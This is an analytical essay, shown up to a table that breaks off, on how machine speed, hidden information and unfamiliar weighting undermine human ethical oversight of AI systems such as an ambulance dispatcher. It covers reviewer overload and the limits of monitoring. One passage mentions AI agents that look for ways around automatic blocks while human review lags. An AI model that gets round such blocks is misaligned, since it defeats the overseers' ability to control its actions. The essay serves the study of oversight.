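# Differences in speed, knowledge and content between machine decisions and human moral judgement, and what they do to ethical oversight

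## The argument and its three parts

Ethical oversight of machines means people evaluating whether a machine's decisions are morally acceptable, with the power to prevent those decisions, correct them or answer for them. An AI system that allocates a city's ambulances shows why this can be difficult. Suppose a man calls after a fall at home, and the system classifies his call as low priority. A free ambulance is six minutes away, but the system sends one that is fourteen minutes away, and his condition gets worse during the extra eight minutes. The system made this choice in a few milliseconds, using traffic and hospital data that no supervisor had seen. It weighed the man's wait against the needs of people who had not yet called, using a weighting that no rulebook specifies.

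A supervisor who has to say whether that decision was acceptable would know what to ask if a colleague had made it. According to one line of argument, the usual questions work badly, or not at all, on machines like this one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he warned that criticism of a fast machine may come long after it could make a difference.

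### Why the nearest ambulance may stay where it is

Holding back the nearest vehicle can be quite sensible. An ambulance that goes to a minor emergency now is missing when a grave one comes in ten minutes later, and some kinds of emergency are predictable enough to plan for, such as traffic injuries in certain districts on a Friday evening. Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026), in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, turn this trade-off into a formula, using data from the emergency service of Rio de Janeiro. Each time a call arrives, their program looks for the assignment of ambulances with the lowest total cost:

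total cost = cost of the responses sent now + cost of the calls left waiting + Γ × expected cost of being short of ambulances later

People choose the value of Γ (the Greek capital gamma), and the larger it is, the more the program keeps in reserve. They also choose the other weights. For example, Guigues and colleagues count a minute of response time for a high-priority patient as heavily as four minutes for a low-priority one.

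Invented figures can show how the man who fell ends up with the distant ambulance. Suppose the system gives each option penalty points and chooses the lower total. Sending the near ambulance adds 6 points for his wait and 12 for the gap it leaves in the district's cover, 18 in all. Sending the distant one adds 14 for his wait and 2 for lost cover, 16 in all, so the distant one goes. If the system had classified his call as high priority, the points for his wait would have counted fourfold. The totals would then have been 36 for the near ambulance and 58 for the distant one, and the near one would have gone. The choice depended on the classification and the figure for lost cover, and the caller could see neither.

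That formula belongs to a conventional program, whose objective people wrote down and anyone can read. The dispatcher in this example is a more advanced system called an AI agent, which pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step. Many agents are built around a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. Other software turns the model's output into actions, such as looking up a hospital's free beds or ordering a vehicle to move, and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. Nobody wrote the rule by which a language model gets from a caller's words to "low priority". The rule, if it can be called one, is spread across billions of numbers that were adjusted during training.

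Parts of this system already have real counterparts. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes the use of AI in emergency call centres as growing exponentially. The European Union's AI Act treats software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches responders as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply that label even to software that only flags a waiting call as life-threatening and leaves the decision to a person. High-risk systems must have human oversight, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The duties start only in December 2027, according to *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a post by the software vendor RAYVN. The law will therefore require human oversight of this kind of machine, and if the argument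 is right, that oversight will be unreliable or worse.

### What people ask of one another

If a human dispatcher had sent the distant ambulance, her supervisor would want to know whether she knew a nearer one was free, whether she held it back on purpose, how long she had to think, and why she did it. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes the order in which people ask such questions. They first notice a norm violation and decide whether somebody caused it. Next they ask whether the person acted intentionally. If so, they consider the person's reasons, and good reasons reduce the blame. If not, they ask whether the person should have prevented the outcome and whether they could have.

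Malle and colleagues also separate judging an event from judging an agent. Anyone may call an outcome bad without explaining why, but blaming somebody carries a burden of proof, and a person who assigns blame without being able to justify it breaks a social rule. The distinction matters for machines because a supervisor can always see that the man's wait was bad but needs more facts to judge the decision that produced it. Even someone who thinks it senseless to blame a machine needs those facts to settle whether the choice was defensible and which people, if any, should answer for it.

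Philosophers make a similar division when they ask what makes a person responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* at least initially treats what a person knew and how much control they had as separate conditions. Ignorance can excuse a person, but a pilot who starts her take-off unaware that the gust lock is still on is to blame if her ignorance is her own fault.

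Each of the three gaps between machines and people upsets some of these questions.

The timing gap is the difference between how fast a machine decides and acts and how fast people can notice, judge and intervene. It makes the question about time to think hard to apply to a machine. With a human dispatcher, haste is a partial excuse and a long pause suggests care. A program's decision time of four milliseconds doesn't suggest either haste or care, because the program may have finished every comparison that its designers gave it. The gap also means that nobody can fairly say the supervisor could have prevented a decision that was over before she knew of it. Sandberg (2019) makes the point about drone pilots in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, noting that faster equipment makes the human the slowest part of the system, while "being morally responsible takes time".

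The knowledge gap is the difference between the information and inferences behind a machine's decision and those available to the person judging it. The usual worry is that the decider knew too little, as with the pilot, but in the ambulance case the evaluator knows too little. She may be unable to tell a brilliant inference from a fault in the traffic feed. Her ignorance may also excuse her, which can make it hard to find anyone who should answer for the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses such cases as "responsibility gaps".

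The content gap is the difference between the considerations and weights that drive a machine's choice and those that people recognise as moral reasons. It complicates the questions about intention and reasons. A human dispatcher who says "I was keeping one back for the motorway" has given a reason that others can accept or reject. A system might instead have learned that calls phrased in a certain way rarely end in a hospital admission, and have given the man a lower priority because of his phrasing. That is a cause of the decision, and perhaps a statistically sound one, but few people would accept it as a reason to let him wait. Observing the system's choices will not always reveal such causes, because different weights can produce the same choice. In the figures above, the system sends the distant ambulance whenever the difference in lost cover is greater than 8.

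People who disagree about who should come first still recognise each other's considerations as moral ones, so disagreement alone does not make a content gap. By that test, the formula of Guigues and colleagues shows only a narrow gap, because everyone accepts that urgency matters and only the exact exchange rate of four to one is unfamiliar.

### How fast is fast

The times differ enormously between kinds of machine. The ambulance figures below come from Guigues and colleagues, and the rest come from Sandberg.

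| Decision | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Program chooses an ambulance (fleets of 6 to 16) | 0.2 to 4 milliseconds on average |
| Automated system trades shares | under 10 milliseconds |
| Control unit decides whether to fire an airbag | 15 to 30 milliseconds after the crash begins |
| Driver, or self-driving car, handles traffic | seconds to tens of seconds |
| Ambulance service dispatches "immediately" | a minute or two |
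| Person plans a car journey | minutes |

A minute is 15,000 times as long as four milliseconds. The comparison is a little unfair to people, since part of the human minute presumably goes on things other than choosing a vehicle. It is also less relevant to oversight than it seems. A dispatcher can still redirect an ambulance that is on its way to a patient, but nobody can reverse the firing of an airbag. Supervision depends on how long the action stays reversible and how many other decisions the supervisor has to attend to in that time.

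### Premises and conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. To evaluate a decision as people evaluate one another's, an evaluator must find out what information lay behind it, what it aimed at, whether there was time to consider it, and what reasons support it.
2. If the evaluation is to prevent harm, the answers must arrive while somebody can still act on them.
3. Some machines decide and act faster than people can notice, judge and intervene (the timing gap).
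4. Some machines decide on information and inferences that the people judging them do not have (the knowledge gap).
5. Some machines choose by considerations and weights that people do not recognise as moral reasons (the content gap).
6. Each gap withholds at least one of the answers in premise 1, or delivers it too late for premise 2.

Conclusion: people cannot evaluate such machines in the way they evaluate one another.

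Premises 3 to 5 are claims of fact, and they may hold for one machine and fail for another. They are also independent, so closing one gap does not close the others, and any one gap is enough to cause trouble. If engineers made the ambulance system wait a minute before each dispatch, the timing gap would shrink, but the supervisor would still not know what the hospital data showed. If they put all the data on her screen, she would have more to read in the same amount of time. A system with ordinary values could still act too fast for her.

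A more basic challenge to premise 1 is that evaluation may not need reasons at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view of the philosopher Scott Robbins, who imagines an AI system that reliably detects a cancer in a way nobody can explain. He holds that knowing about the cancer is worth more than knowing how the system found it. The reply is that in some settings only the quality of the outcome matters, while in others the procedure matters too. In ambulance dispatch, a city may care mostly about how many patients survive, but the man who fell has a fair claim to hear why he waited.

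### A strong and a weak conclusion

"Cannot" in the conclusion is ambiguous. In the strong form of the argument, human-style evaluation of such machines is impossible because the ordinary questions would not fit them, however much time, data or skill people had. In the weak form, such evaluation is unreliable when people do it case by case and in real time, though they might do it well under other conditions.

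The strong form of the argument needs a deep difference between machines and people. Sparrow (2021) offers one candidate in *Why machines cannot be moral*, arguing that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and not just for anyone who faces a similar situation. If that is right, the ambulance system never faced the dilemma, and asking for its reasons mistakes what kind of thing it is. But Sparrow is criticising the project of building ethics into machines, and concluding that people cannot judge what machines do takes a further step. A supervisor could agree with Sparrow's whole argument and still find that the system treated the man badly.

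The strong form also risks proving too much, because if a hidden decision process ruled out evaluation, people could not evaluate one another either. People reach moral verdicts through processes that range from quick intuition to slow deliberation, and much of this is hidden from view. The philosopher Gideon Rosen, cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that anyone can easily establish whether another person knowingly acted against their own better judgement, because minds are opaque, including one's own. A defender of the strong form has to show that the opacity of machines differs in kind from that of people, not just in degree.

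The weak form requires much less, and Wiener's warning supports only this version, since he allowed that people might come to understand any machine "sooner or later". It also has less force when the machine's decisions are mundane. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) grants that it is hard to settle on a standard for judging a moral machine, partly because people disagree, but it advises against exaggerating the practical importance of this difficulty so long as decisions stay mundane. Many ambulance calls are mundane in this sense, because the nearest suitable vehicle is free and nobody would object to sending it. However, the supervisor may not be able to identify the contested cases until they are over.

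### Four occasions for oversight

People can exercise oversight before deployment, during action, after the event, or by evaluating the system as a whole. If the strong form is true, human-style evaluation fails in all four cases. The weak form concerns oversight during action, when a supervisor would have to approve, veto or stop a single dispatch as it happens. All three gaps affect the supervisor at that moment.

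Before deployment, the timing gap hardly matters. Officials can argue for months about the value of Γ. They can run the system on simulated Friday nights, or use what *Implementations in Machine Ethics* calls a model checker, a program that exhaustively tests whether a machine keeps to a given set of specifications. For the largest fleet whose timings Guigues and colleagues list, the computer needed about four days of preparatory calculation before it could take its first call. Most of the work behind each fast decision was therefore done in advance, which gives officials more to judge at this stage. The weakness of judging beforehand is that nobody knows which cases will come, and specifications cover only what their writers thought of.

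After the event, investigators have time and may have a log of the data. They can ask why the system classified the fall as low priority, change the classification rule, and compensate the man, but they cannot give him back the eight minutes. The knowledge and content gaps may remain as wide as before, because a log helps only investigators who can interpret it.

Evaluating the system as a whole would mean looking at thousands of dispatches together, while the other three would mostly look at one decision or one rule. Comparing response times by district would show whether poorer areas wait longer, which no single case could reveal, without anyone having to reconstruct the reasoning behind a particular dispatch. But because the comparison leaves out that reasoning, it cannot show whether the wait was justified for the man who fell.

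## Theory of the timing gap

A supervisor who wants to change a single ambulance dispatch has to notice it, judge it and act on it before the ambulance arrives. Wiener explained in 1960 why people may fail at this, and his argument includes steps beyond the warning that criticism can come too late. Later writers disputed one of those steps and made others precise enough to use in calculations.

### Wiener's argument, step by step

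Wiener starts from two delays. The first is the time people take to react. A driver may see a wall but hit it before he can brake. The second is the time people take to understand a machine. Working out how it behaves could take them longer than the machine needs to finish its task, perhaps generations. A supervisor might redirect an ambulance within a minute but need months to discover that the system misjudges a certain kind of fall. To address the second delay, Wiener proposes that people's understanding of their machines should grow in step with the machines' performance.

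People control things through feedback. They act, see what happened and adjust. Without timely information, people who have the power to stop a machine don't know when to do so. Wiener compares this lack of feedback to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because the body no longer signals where its limbs are. Similarly, a supervisor whose information about the city's ambulances is two hours old has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, also distinguishes the authority to intervene from the "temporal capacity" to use it while the outcome can still change. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes largely a formality if a reviewer lacks time, evidence, authority or a means of changing the outcome.

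A machine does not have to work in milliseconds to cause this problem. Wiener imagines a factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The problem comes from "two distinct time scales" that do not mesh, whichever party is faster. Wiener's example of a faster human is the individual scientist. Science develops so slowly that one person sees only a small part of it and can hardly tell whether it serves the ends he cares about. A city that changes the value of Γ may be in the same position, since the effect on survival could take years to appear in its statistics.

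Wiener draws his best-known conclusion from these steps: if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) explains why this is so demanding. People pursuing a goal usually plan up to a point, look at the result, and plan again, but the designer of a machine that nobody can inspect until it finishes has to foresee every step. Fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, help only against dangers that somebody has already recognised.

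The conclusion is conditional, and the condition holds only partly for the ambulance system because a dispatcher can recall a vehicle. The city therefore does not need a perfect objective before the first call. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric feedback unless it had a handle that let him take over. But the handle helps only if the passenger sees the danger early enough, which was the difficulty Wiener started from.

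### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the checkers program that Wiener had used as evidence, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, from Today in Science History, reproduces an abridged passage in which Samuel denies that a machine has a will and holds that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions a machine appears to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by rules the programmer specified. He adds that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

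Samuel's own program is a good test of this. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, describes how Samuel stored a model of the board, programmed the machine to look ahead at possible replies, and added two learning routines. One recorded past positions and how they had turned out, and the other improved the way the program appraised a position. Samuel plainly supplied the aim of winning and the routines, but the program's final appraisals came from its games. According to Wiener's 1960 paper, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training the program could clearly outplay its programmer.

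In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener says that a checkers program systematically beat its inventor, Samuel, "until he learned a little more about checkers". Samuel's recovery doesn't seem to have lasted, since Burck reported that October that the machine consistently beat him. Samuel told Burck that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant to play down the machine's ability, but his explanation also implies a timing gap, because a person who needs years to repeat an analysis cannot check it during the game.

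Samuel's claim about where a machine's aims come from is therefore compatible with Wiener's warning, which doesn't depend on the machine having a will. Wiener feared that a machine would follow its instructions too literally, as in the bottle factory, where the plant does exactly what its owner asked and ruins him. The plant acts only on what was put into it, but the owner still discovers the problem too late.

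Samuel's position is even harder to defend for systems built around language models, because no programmer wrote the rule the model uses to classify a call. His statement remains true if "rules specified by the programmer" includes the training procedure, but it no longer implies that any person intended what the system does. Perhaps nobody at the ambulance service meant callers who phrase things a certain way to wait longer. In Burck's account, Samuel also held that a machine cannot do something until people have shown it how, and that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it simulates. Language models are strong evidence against this, since developers train them to do tasks whose steps nobody could write down.

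Samuel's argument about responsibility is stronger. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. If a machine's aims come from people, those people can be asked to answer for them, however fast the machine runs. Wiener would probably have agreed, because *God & Golem, Inc.* criticises people who hand a dangerous decision to a device to escape responsibility for it. The two men disagreed about whether people could act in time, which Samuel's argument about where intentions come from doesn't settle. Samuel did grant in 1981 that computers had exceeded Wiener's early expectations, and that this would have made Wiener even more anxious.

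### Sandberg's two gaps

Wiener described a single mismatch between people and machines, which Sandberg divides into two kinds of gap. "Cybernetic gaps" are differences in speed between computation and its control. "Ethical gaps" are differences in speed between computation and the human world, and they make it hard to set goals for computers. In the ambulance case, a cybernetic gap would mean that the system moves vehicles faster than anyone can call them back. An ethical gap would mean that it encounters new kinds of trade-off faster than the city can decide how to handle them. Sandberg expects a growing number of situations in which someone or something must act without a policy.

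Engineers can narrow a cybernetic gap by automating the controller, but Sandberg points out that this creates a problem of delegation, because an automatic brake such as a stock market's circuit breaker stops only the events its designers described. An ethical gap is harder to narrow by engineering, because people still need roughly as much time as before to understand a situation and deliberate about it.

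Sandberg's starkest example of a limit on deliberation is the flight time of nuclear missiles. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is just about long enough for a telephone call and some negotiation. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes 5 minutes, which leaves extremely little time to deliberate after an accidental launch. The missile's flight time sets this limit, not the speed of any computer. Faster computing could even help, because any time software saves in checking a radar signal gives officials more time to think.

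But he also argues that a decision rationally has to wait until somebody or something is confident enough that the triggering condition has occurred. Sensors and communications now often delay decisions more than computing does. Acting earlier means acting on less evidence, so the practical limit on speed is how much uncertainty people will accept.

This weakens the timing gap for a machine like the dispatcher. Its program can choose a vehicle in four milliseconds, but a frightened caller needs much longer to explain what happened. If the next useful fact will arrive in thirty seconds, waiting for it may lead to a better decision, and a supervisor could use that time. But every minute of waiting harms a man on the floor, and competitors in a market may profit from being first even when they are less careful. How much uncertainty to accept before sending an ambulance is also a moral question,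 although people can debate it in advance.

### Correcting on old information

Delay can make control unstable, which is worse than making it late. In Sandberg's example of steering a boat, a helmsman who reacts too slowly oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side. The swinging stops when the controller becomes fast enough, a change he calls a "cybernetic feedback shift". A short equation shows where the boundary between swinging and stable control lies.

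Let x be the number of ambulances by which the city's reserve falls short of its target, with a negative number meaning a surplus. The supervisor corrects the shortage at a rate k, but her figures are always out of date by a delay T. The rate at which the shortage changes is then

x′(t) = −k · x(t − T)

where x′(t) is the change per hour at time t, and x(t − T) is the shortage as it stood T hours earlier. With k = 0.5 per hour, a report of four missing vehicles makes her add two vehicles an hour.

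To find out whether the shortage dies away, mathematicians try solutions of the form e^(λt), which shrink if the real part of λ is negative and grow if it is positive. Putting this into the equation gives

λ = −k · e^(−λT)

On the borderline the solution swings with constant amplitude, so λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω, where ω is the speed of the swing. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions, cos(ωT) = 0 and ω = k · sin(ωT). The smallest positive solution has ωT = π/2 and ω = k, so the borderline lies at kT = π/2, or about 1.57. *Delay equations in biology*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh, gives this derivation and uses a theorem by Hayes to confirm that x returns to zero exactly when kT is below that value.

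For a two-hour delay, the highest safe correction rate is therefore about 0.79 per hour. The table shows what happens at rates above and below this if the reserve has been four vehicles short for at least two hours when the supervisor starts to act. The vehicle numbers are rounded and come from solving the equation one two-hour interval at a time.

| Correction rate k | k × T | Start | First overshoot | Next swing |
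|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per hour | 1 | 4 short | 2 too many, after 4 hours | 1 short, after about 9 hours |
| 1 per hour | 2 | 4 short | 6 too many, after 3 hours | 8 short, after about 7 hours |

At the higher rate the supervisor closes the shortage within the first hour, but her figures still show a shortage until the third hour, so she keeps adding vehicles. She then sees a large surplus, releases too many, and ends up worse off than at the start. She has read the figures correctly and made each correction in the direction they indicated. Reacting more strongly, her natural response to a crisis, makes matters worse here, and she can avoid this only by correcting more gently or getting more recent figures. If the delay fell to one hour, she could safely correct twice as hard.

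Real delays vary, which makes the limit slightly stricter. Stavroulakis and Braverman (2020), in *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations*, trace the history of a result for changing delays. If the longest delay multiplied by the highest correction rate stays below 3/2, the quantity returns to zero, and no larger constant works for every pattern of delay. For the dispatcher, this lowers the guaranteed safe rate only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75 per hour. The dependence on the longest delay is more awkward, because a supervisor whose figures are usually half an hour old but sometimes four hours old can rely on the guarantee only at rates below about 0.38 per hour.

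In this equation the shortage just sits there until somebody corrects it. Many problems grow by themselves. When ambulances are scarce, each one has to drive further to reach its next patient and stays busy longer, which makes the scarcity worse. If the shortage grows at a rate a when left alone, the equation becomes

x′(t) = a · x(t) − k · x(t − T)

Hayes's theorem also covers this case, but it requires aT to be less than 1, a condition the simpler equation lacks. If the uncorrected shortage would grow at a rate of 0.3 per hour, then with the two-hour delay, correction works only if k is between about 0.30 and 0.61 per hour. A weaker response cannot offset the growth, and a stronger one overshoots. At a growth rate of 0.5 per hour or more, no value of k works.

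This comes closest to a formal statement of what worried Wiener. If a problem doubles in less than about 0.7 of the delay, a supervisor who corrects in proportion to old figures cannot contain it, however much power they have. With a two-hour delay, that applies to any problem that doubles in under about 83 minutes. Sandberg gives a historical version, in which an empire cannot hold a province that can entrench itself before the army arrives from the capital. His remedy is to give power to local governors, which in effect shortens the delay by putting the controller nearer to the trouble.

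Another way to handle the delay is to act on a forecast of the present instead of a report of the past. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, notes that a controller who is too slow to react may have to act on predictions. It adds that people may be poor at predicting a fast and complex AI system, and that prediction becomes harder if the system is working against them. A supervisor could probably forecast the demand for ambulances on a Friday evening quite well, but would probably find it harder to forecast what an AI agent will do in a situation it has not met before.

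### What the equation leaves out

The reserve of vehicles suits this kind of mathematics because it is a single number with an agreed target. Moral evaluation often has neither a single number nor an agreed target. A supervisor who asks whether the man who fell should have waited cannot measure how far the decision was from the right one, and two supervisors may disagree about which way to correct it.

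In the equation, a later correction also cancels earlier harm. A reserve that swings from four short to two over and then settles counts as a success. But a surplus four hours later does nothing for the people who had to wait during the shortage. Stability is at best a necessary part of acceptable control, and it has hardly any meaning for decisions as final as firing an airbag, because no later decision can correct them.

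The equation also leaves out what happens during the delay. *Delay equations in biology* remarks that such equations simplify matters because people do not know what is physically going on during the delay. In ethical oversight, part of the delay is time spent judging. A supervisor who takes ten minutes to listen to a recording of the call may reach a better verdict than one who takes ten seconds, so shortening T can make the correction worse as well as earlier. The equation has no term for the quality of the verdict, so it counts time spent thinking only as a loss.

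The equation also doesn't cover switching the system off. A supervisor who can halt all automatic dispatching only has to act before the harm is done, and doesn't have to choose a correction rate. The equation shows only that delay can by itself defeat correction, even with perfect agreement about the goal, unlimited authority and no errors in the data.

### Latency and throughput

Oversight can fail because corrections come too late or because there are too many decisions to review, and people often confuse these problems by calling both "speed". Latency is the time between a machine's action and the earliest effective human response to it. Throughput is the number of decisions that can be made, or properly reviewed, in a given period.

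The case of the man who fell shows how latency affects a single decision. The near ambulance was six minutes away and the distant one fourteen. If a reviewer overrules the system after four minutes, and the near ambulance is still free, it reaches him at minute ten, which saves four of the eight lost minutes. After eight minutes, overruling the system saves no time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI models build, defend and test, applies the same idea to any human review, requiring that the window for the decision be longer than a competent reviewer needs. Where the window is shorter, the action should be governed by limits that people fix in advance rather than queued for approval. The paper also calls for a halt that staff have tested and can complete within the "consequence horizon".

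Throughput is a matter of arithmetic. Proper review of every decision is possible only if

decisions per day × minutes per review ≤ reviewers × review minutes per reviewer

Suppose the system makes 6,000 decisions a day, counting every dispatch, diversion and repositioning of a vehicle, and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing them all would take 24,000 minutes. A reviewer with eight hours a day for reviews has 480 minutes, so the city would need 50 reviewers. A single reviewer could cover 120 decisions, or 2 per cent. If the rules required her to approve all 6,000, she would have 4.8 seconds for each, before allowing for fatigue.

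Two papers from 2026 build theories on this inequality. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes it as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Coverage is the ratio C/(VL), which is 0.02 for the single reviewer. When coverage falls below one, reviewers skip some items or give each one less attention, and either way they catch a smaller share of the errors.

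Naito's main result is that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers with no further hiring delays this by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

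Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. Ambulance calls don't fit that description well, because software does not increase the number of people who fall at home. A city could probably hire enough people to review its dispatches. The result would apply more strongly if the system began to reposition every vehicle every minute and each move required a review.

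Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, focus more on who answers for the decisions. They discuss software written by AI agents, where automatic checks test each change and a person must approve it. They call the rate at which decisions arrive G, and the rate at which a person can properly verify them H. When G is no greater than H, the person who approves a change also understands it. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, which depends on the workplace, approval becomes a ritual in which the reviewer relies on signals such as a green tick from the automatic checks. The reviewer still has the authority to decide but no longer has the capacity to understand the changes, and nobody else has both. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum.

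They also argue that adding more automatic checks makes the vacuum worse, because a hurried reviewer will look at the signals that are quick to read instead of the change itself. An organisation then has three options: slow the flow of decisions, make somebody responsible for whole batches or for the system, or let the system act by itself and accept liability.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and its strongest claim, that verification suddenly stops working altogether, depends on the assumption that each decision needs its own approval. Without that rule, the single reviewer could examine 120 dispatches properly and leave the other 5,880 unreviewed, so some real review would still take place. The evidence that Naito cites from patent offices looks more like a gradual decline. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more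 patents, and those patents are less often valid. A rule that one person must approve everything is dangerous because the records will show 6,000 approvals but not how little checking each one received.

Latency and throughput affect each other through the queue. With 49 reviewers instead of 50, the city falls behind by 120 decisions a day, and after fifty days the backlog is 6,000. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it, so a new case then waits about a day for its review. Even 50 reviewers are enough only on average. Spread around the clock, about 17 of them are on duty at any moment, all constantly busy, so any burst of calls starts a queue. If each has one full case to finish before reaching the man who fell, his review ends at minute eight, too late to help him.

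*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes the same effect at companies that use AI agents for their own work, where other AI systems monitor the agents and flag suspicious activity for staff. The paper proposes measuring "time-to-review-and-patch", the time staff take to examine a flagged problem and fix it. A surge of flags lengthens this time, and the paper suggests that governments could treat an increase as a warning that reviewers may be overwhelmed. The agents keep working at machine speed until staff pause the activity. Automatic blocking is of limited help because it generally stops single actions, and the agent can then look for a way around the block.

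Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, but it doesn't reduce the time one person needs to judge a case. With a thousand reviewers on duty, one of them could open the man's case as soon as the system dispatched the distant ambulance, but would still need four minutes to decide whether that was right.

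## Theory of the knowledge and content gaps

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer might be unable to tell whether the system was right to send the distant ambulance to the man who fell. She would need to know what the system had inferred about the rest of the evening (the knowledge gap) and how heavily it weighed his wait against other people's (the content gap). This is difficult largely because the two gaps can look exactly alike from outside.

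### Opacity

Philosophers of science met a version of this problem when scientists began to rely on computer simulations that nobody could follow step by step. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if, at that time, the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

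On the night of the call, the dispatch is opaque to a supervisor who hasn't seen the hospital data. It may be less opaque to an engineer with access to the logs, and to the supervisor herself after a six-month inquiry. Wiener's worry about late comprehension applies to decisions that people can understand only after the action is over. Essential opacity would be permanent, and the strong form of the argument, that human-style evaluation is impossible, depends on something like it.

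Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce or understand them in practice. A language model with billions of numbers seems to qualify, but a lot depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys allows that this varies with the kind of process, and that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include. A supervisor judging a dispatch needs to know whether the system predicted a crash on the motorway and whether the man's phrasing counted against him, but she doesn't need every multiplication. Those two facts could be discoverable even if the calculation as a whole were essentially opaque, so a defender of the strong form has to show that the morally relevant elements can't be discovered either.

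An engineer could print out every number in a language model and not find "urgency" anywhere. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case, a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be a mountain of tape, and nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts.

However, better methods can remove opacity. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found a direct solution to equations that a simulation now solves step by step, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. This makes it hard to say which processes are essentially opaque, because it is unclear whether a person's "nature" includes tools they might one day use.

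### Whose evidence counts

Even if the supervisor learns what information the machine had, she still has to decide whether to judge the dispatch by that information or by her own.

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a puzzle that shows why this matters. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is rising, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one drowns everyone, and blocking neither drowns one miner. If the chances are even, blocking either shaft drowns five miners on average, so the rescuers should block neither.

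Objectivists think that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, known and unknown, so they have to say that the rescuers ought to block the shaft the miners are in. This "ought" seems useless to anyone trying to decide what to do. Objectivists reply that people can be justified in thinking they ought to do something if it is probably the best choice in light of all the facts. The miners case is awkward for this reply because the rescuers know for certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best choice in light of all the facts, yet it still seems to be what they should do.

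*Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. The evidence-relative sense replaces our actual beliefs with the ones our evidence gives us decisive reason to hold. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sketches a more formal version, in which "ought" is always relative to a body of information, and an act's expected value is calculated from that information. The same act can then be right relative to one body of information and wrong relative to another without contradiction.

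If a machine controls the sandbags and its sensor picks up voices in shaft A, it blocks A immediately. To a supervisor without access to the sensor data, the machine seems to have risked ten lives to save one. The decision is right given the machine's evidence but reckless given hers, even though both count every death equally.

Which evidence to use seems to depend on what the verdict is for. An inquiry into whether the decision was defensible should use the evidence the machine had, just as it would for a human dispatcher. A supervisor deciding whether to override the machine can use only her own evidence, but that includes the machine's choice. If it has picked the right shaft in 99 of 100 similar cases, its choice is strong evidence that the miners are in A, and she may be right to defer to it without knowing its reasons. But she can infer where the miners are from its choice only if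 she already knows that it is trying to save them.

### One choice, several explanations

The ambulance case shows what happens when the supervisor doesn't know this. Suppose the dispatcher holds back a vehicle, which does the caller 10 points of harm, to avert a possible harm of 100 points to somebody else. The supervisor puts the chance of that harm at 5 per cent. By her figures, holding back does 10 points of harm to prevent an expected 5, so it looks wrong, although several different machines would have done it.

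| Possible explanation | Expected harm averted | Cost to the caller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine shares the supervisor's figures | 5% × 100 = 5 | 10 | Send the vehicle |
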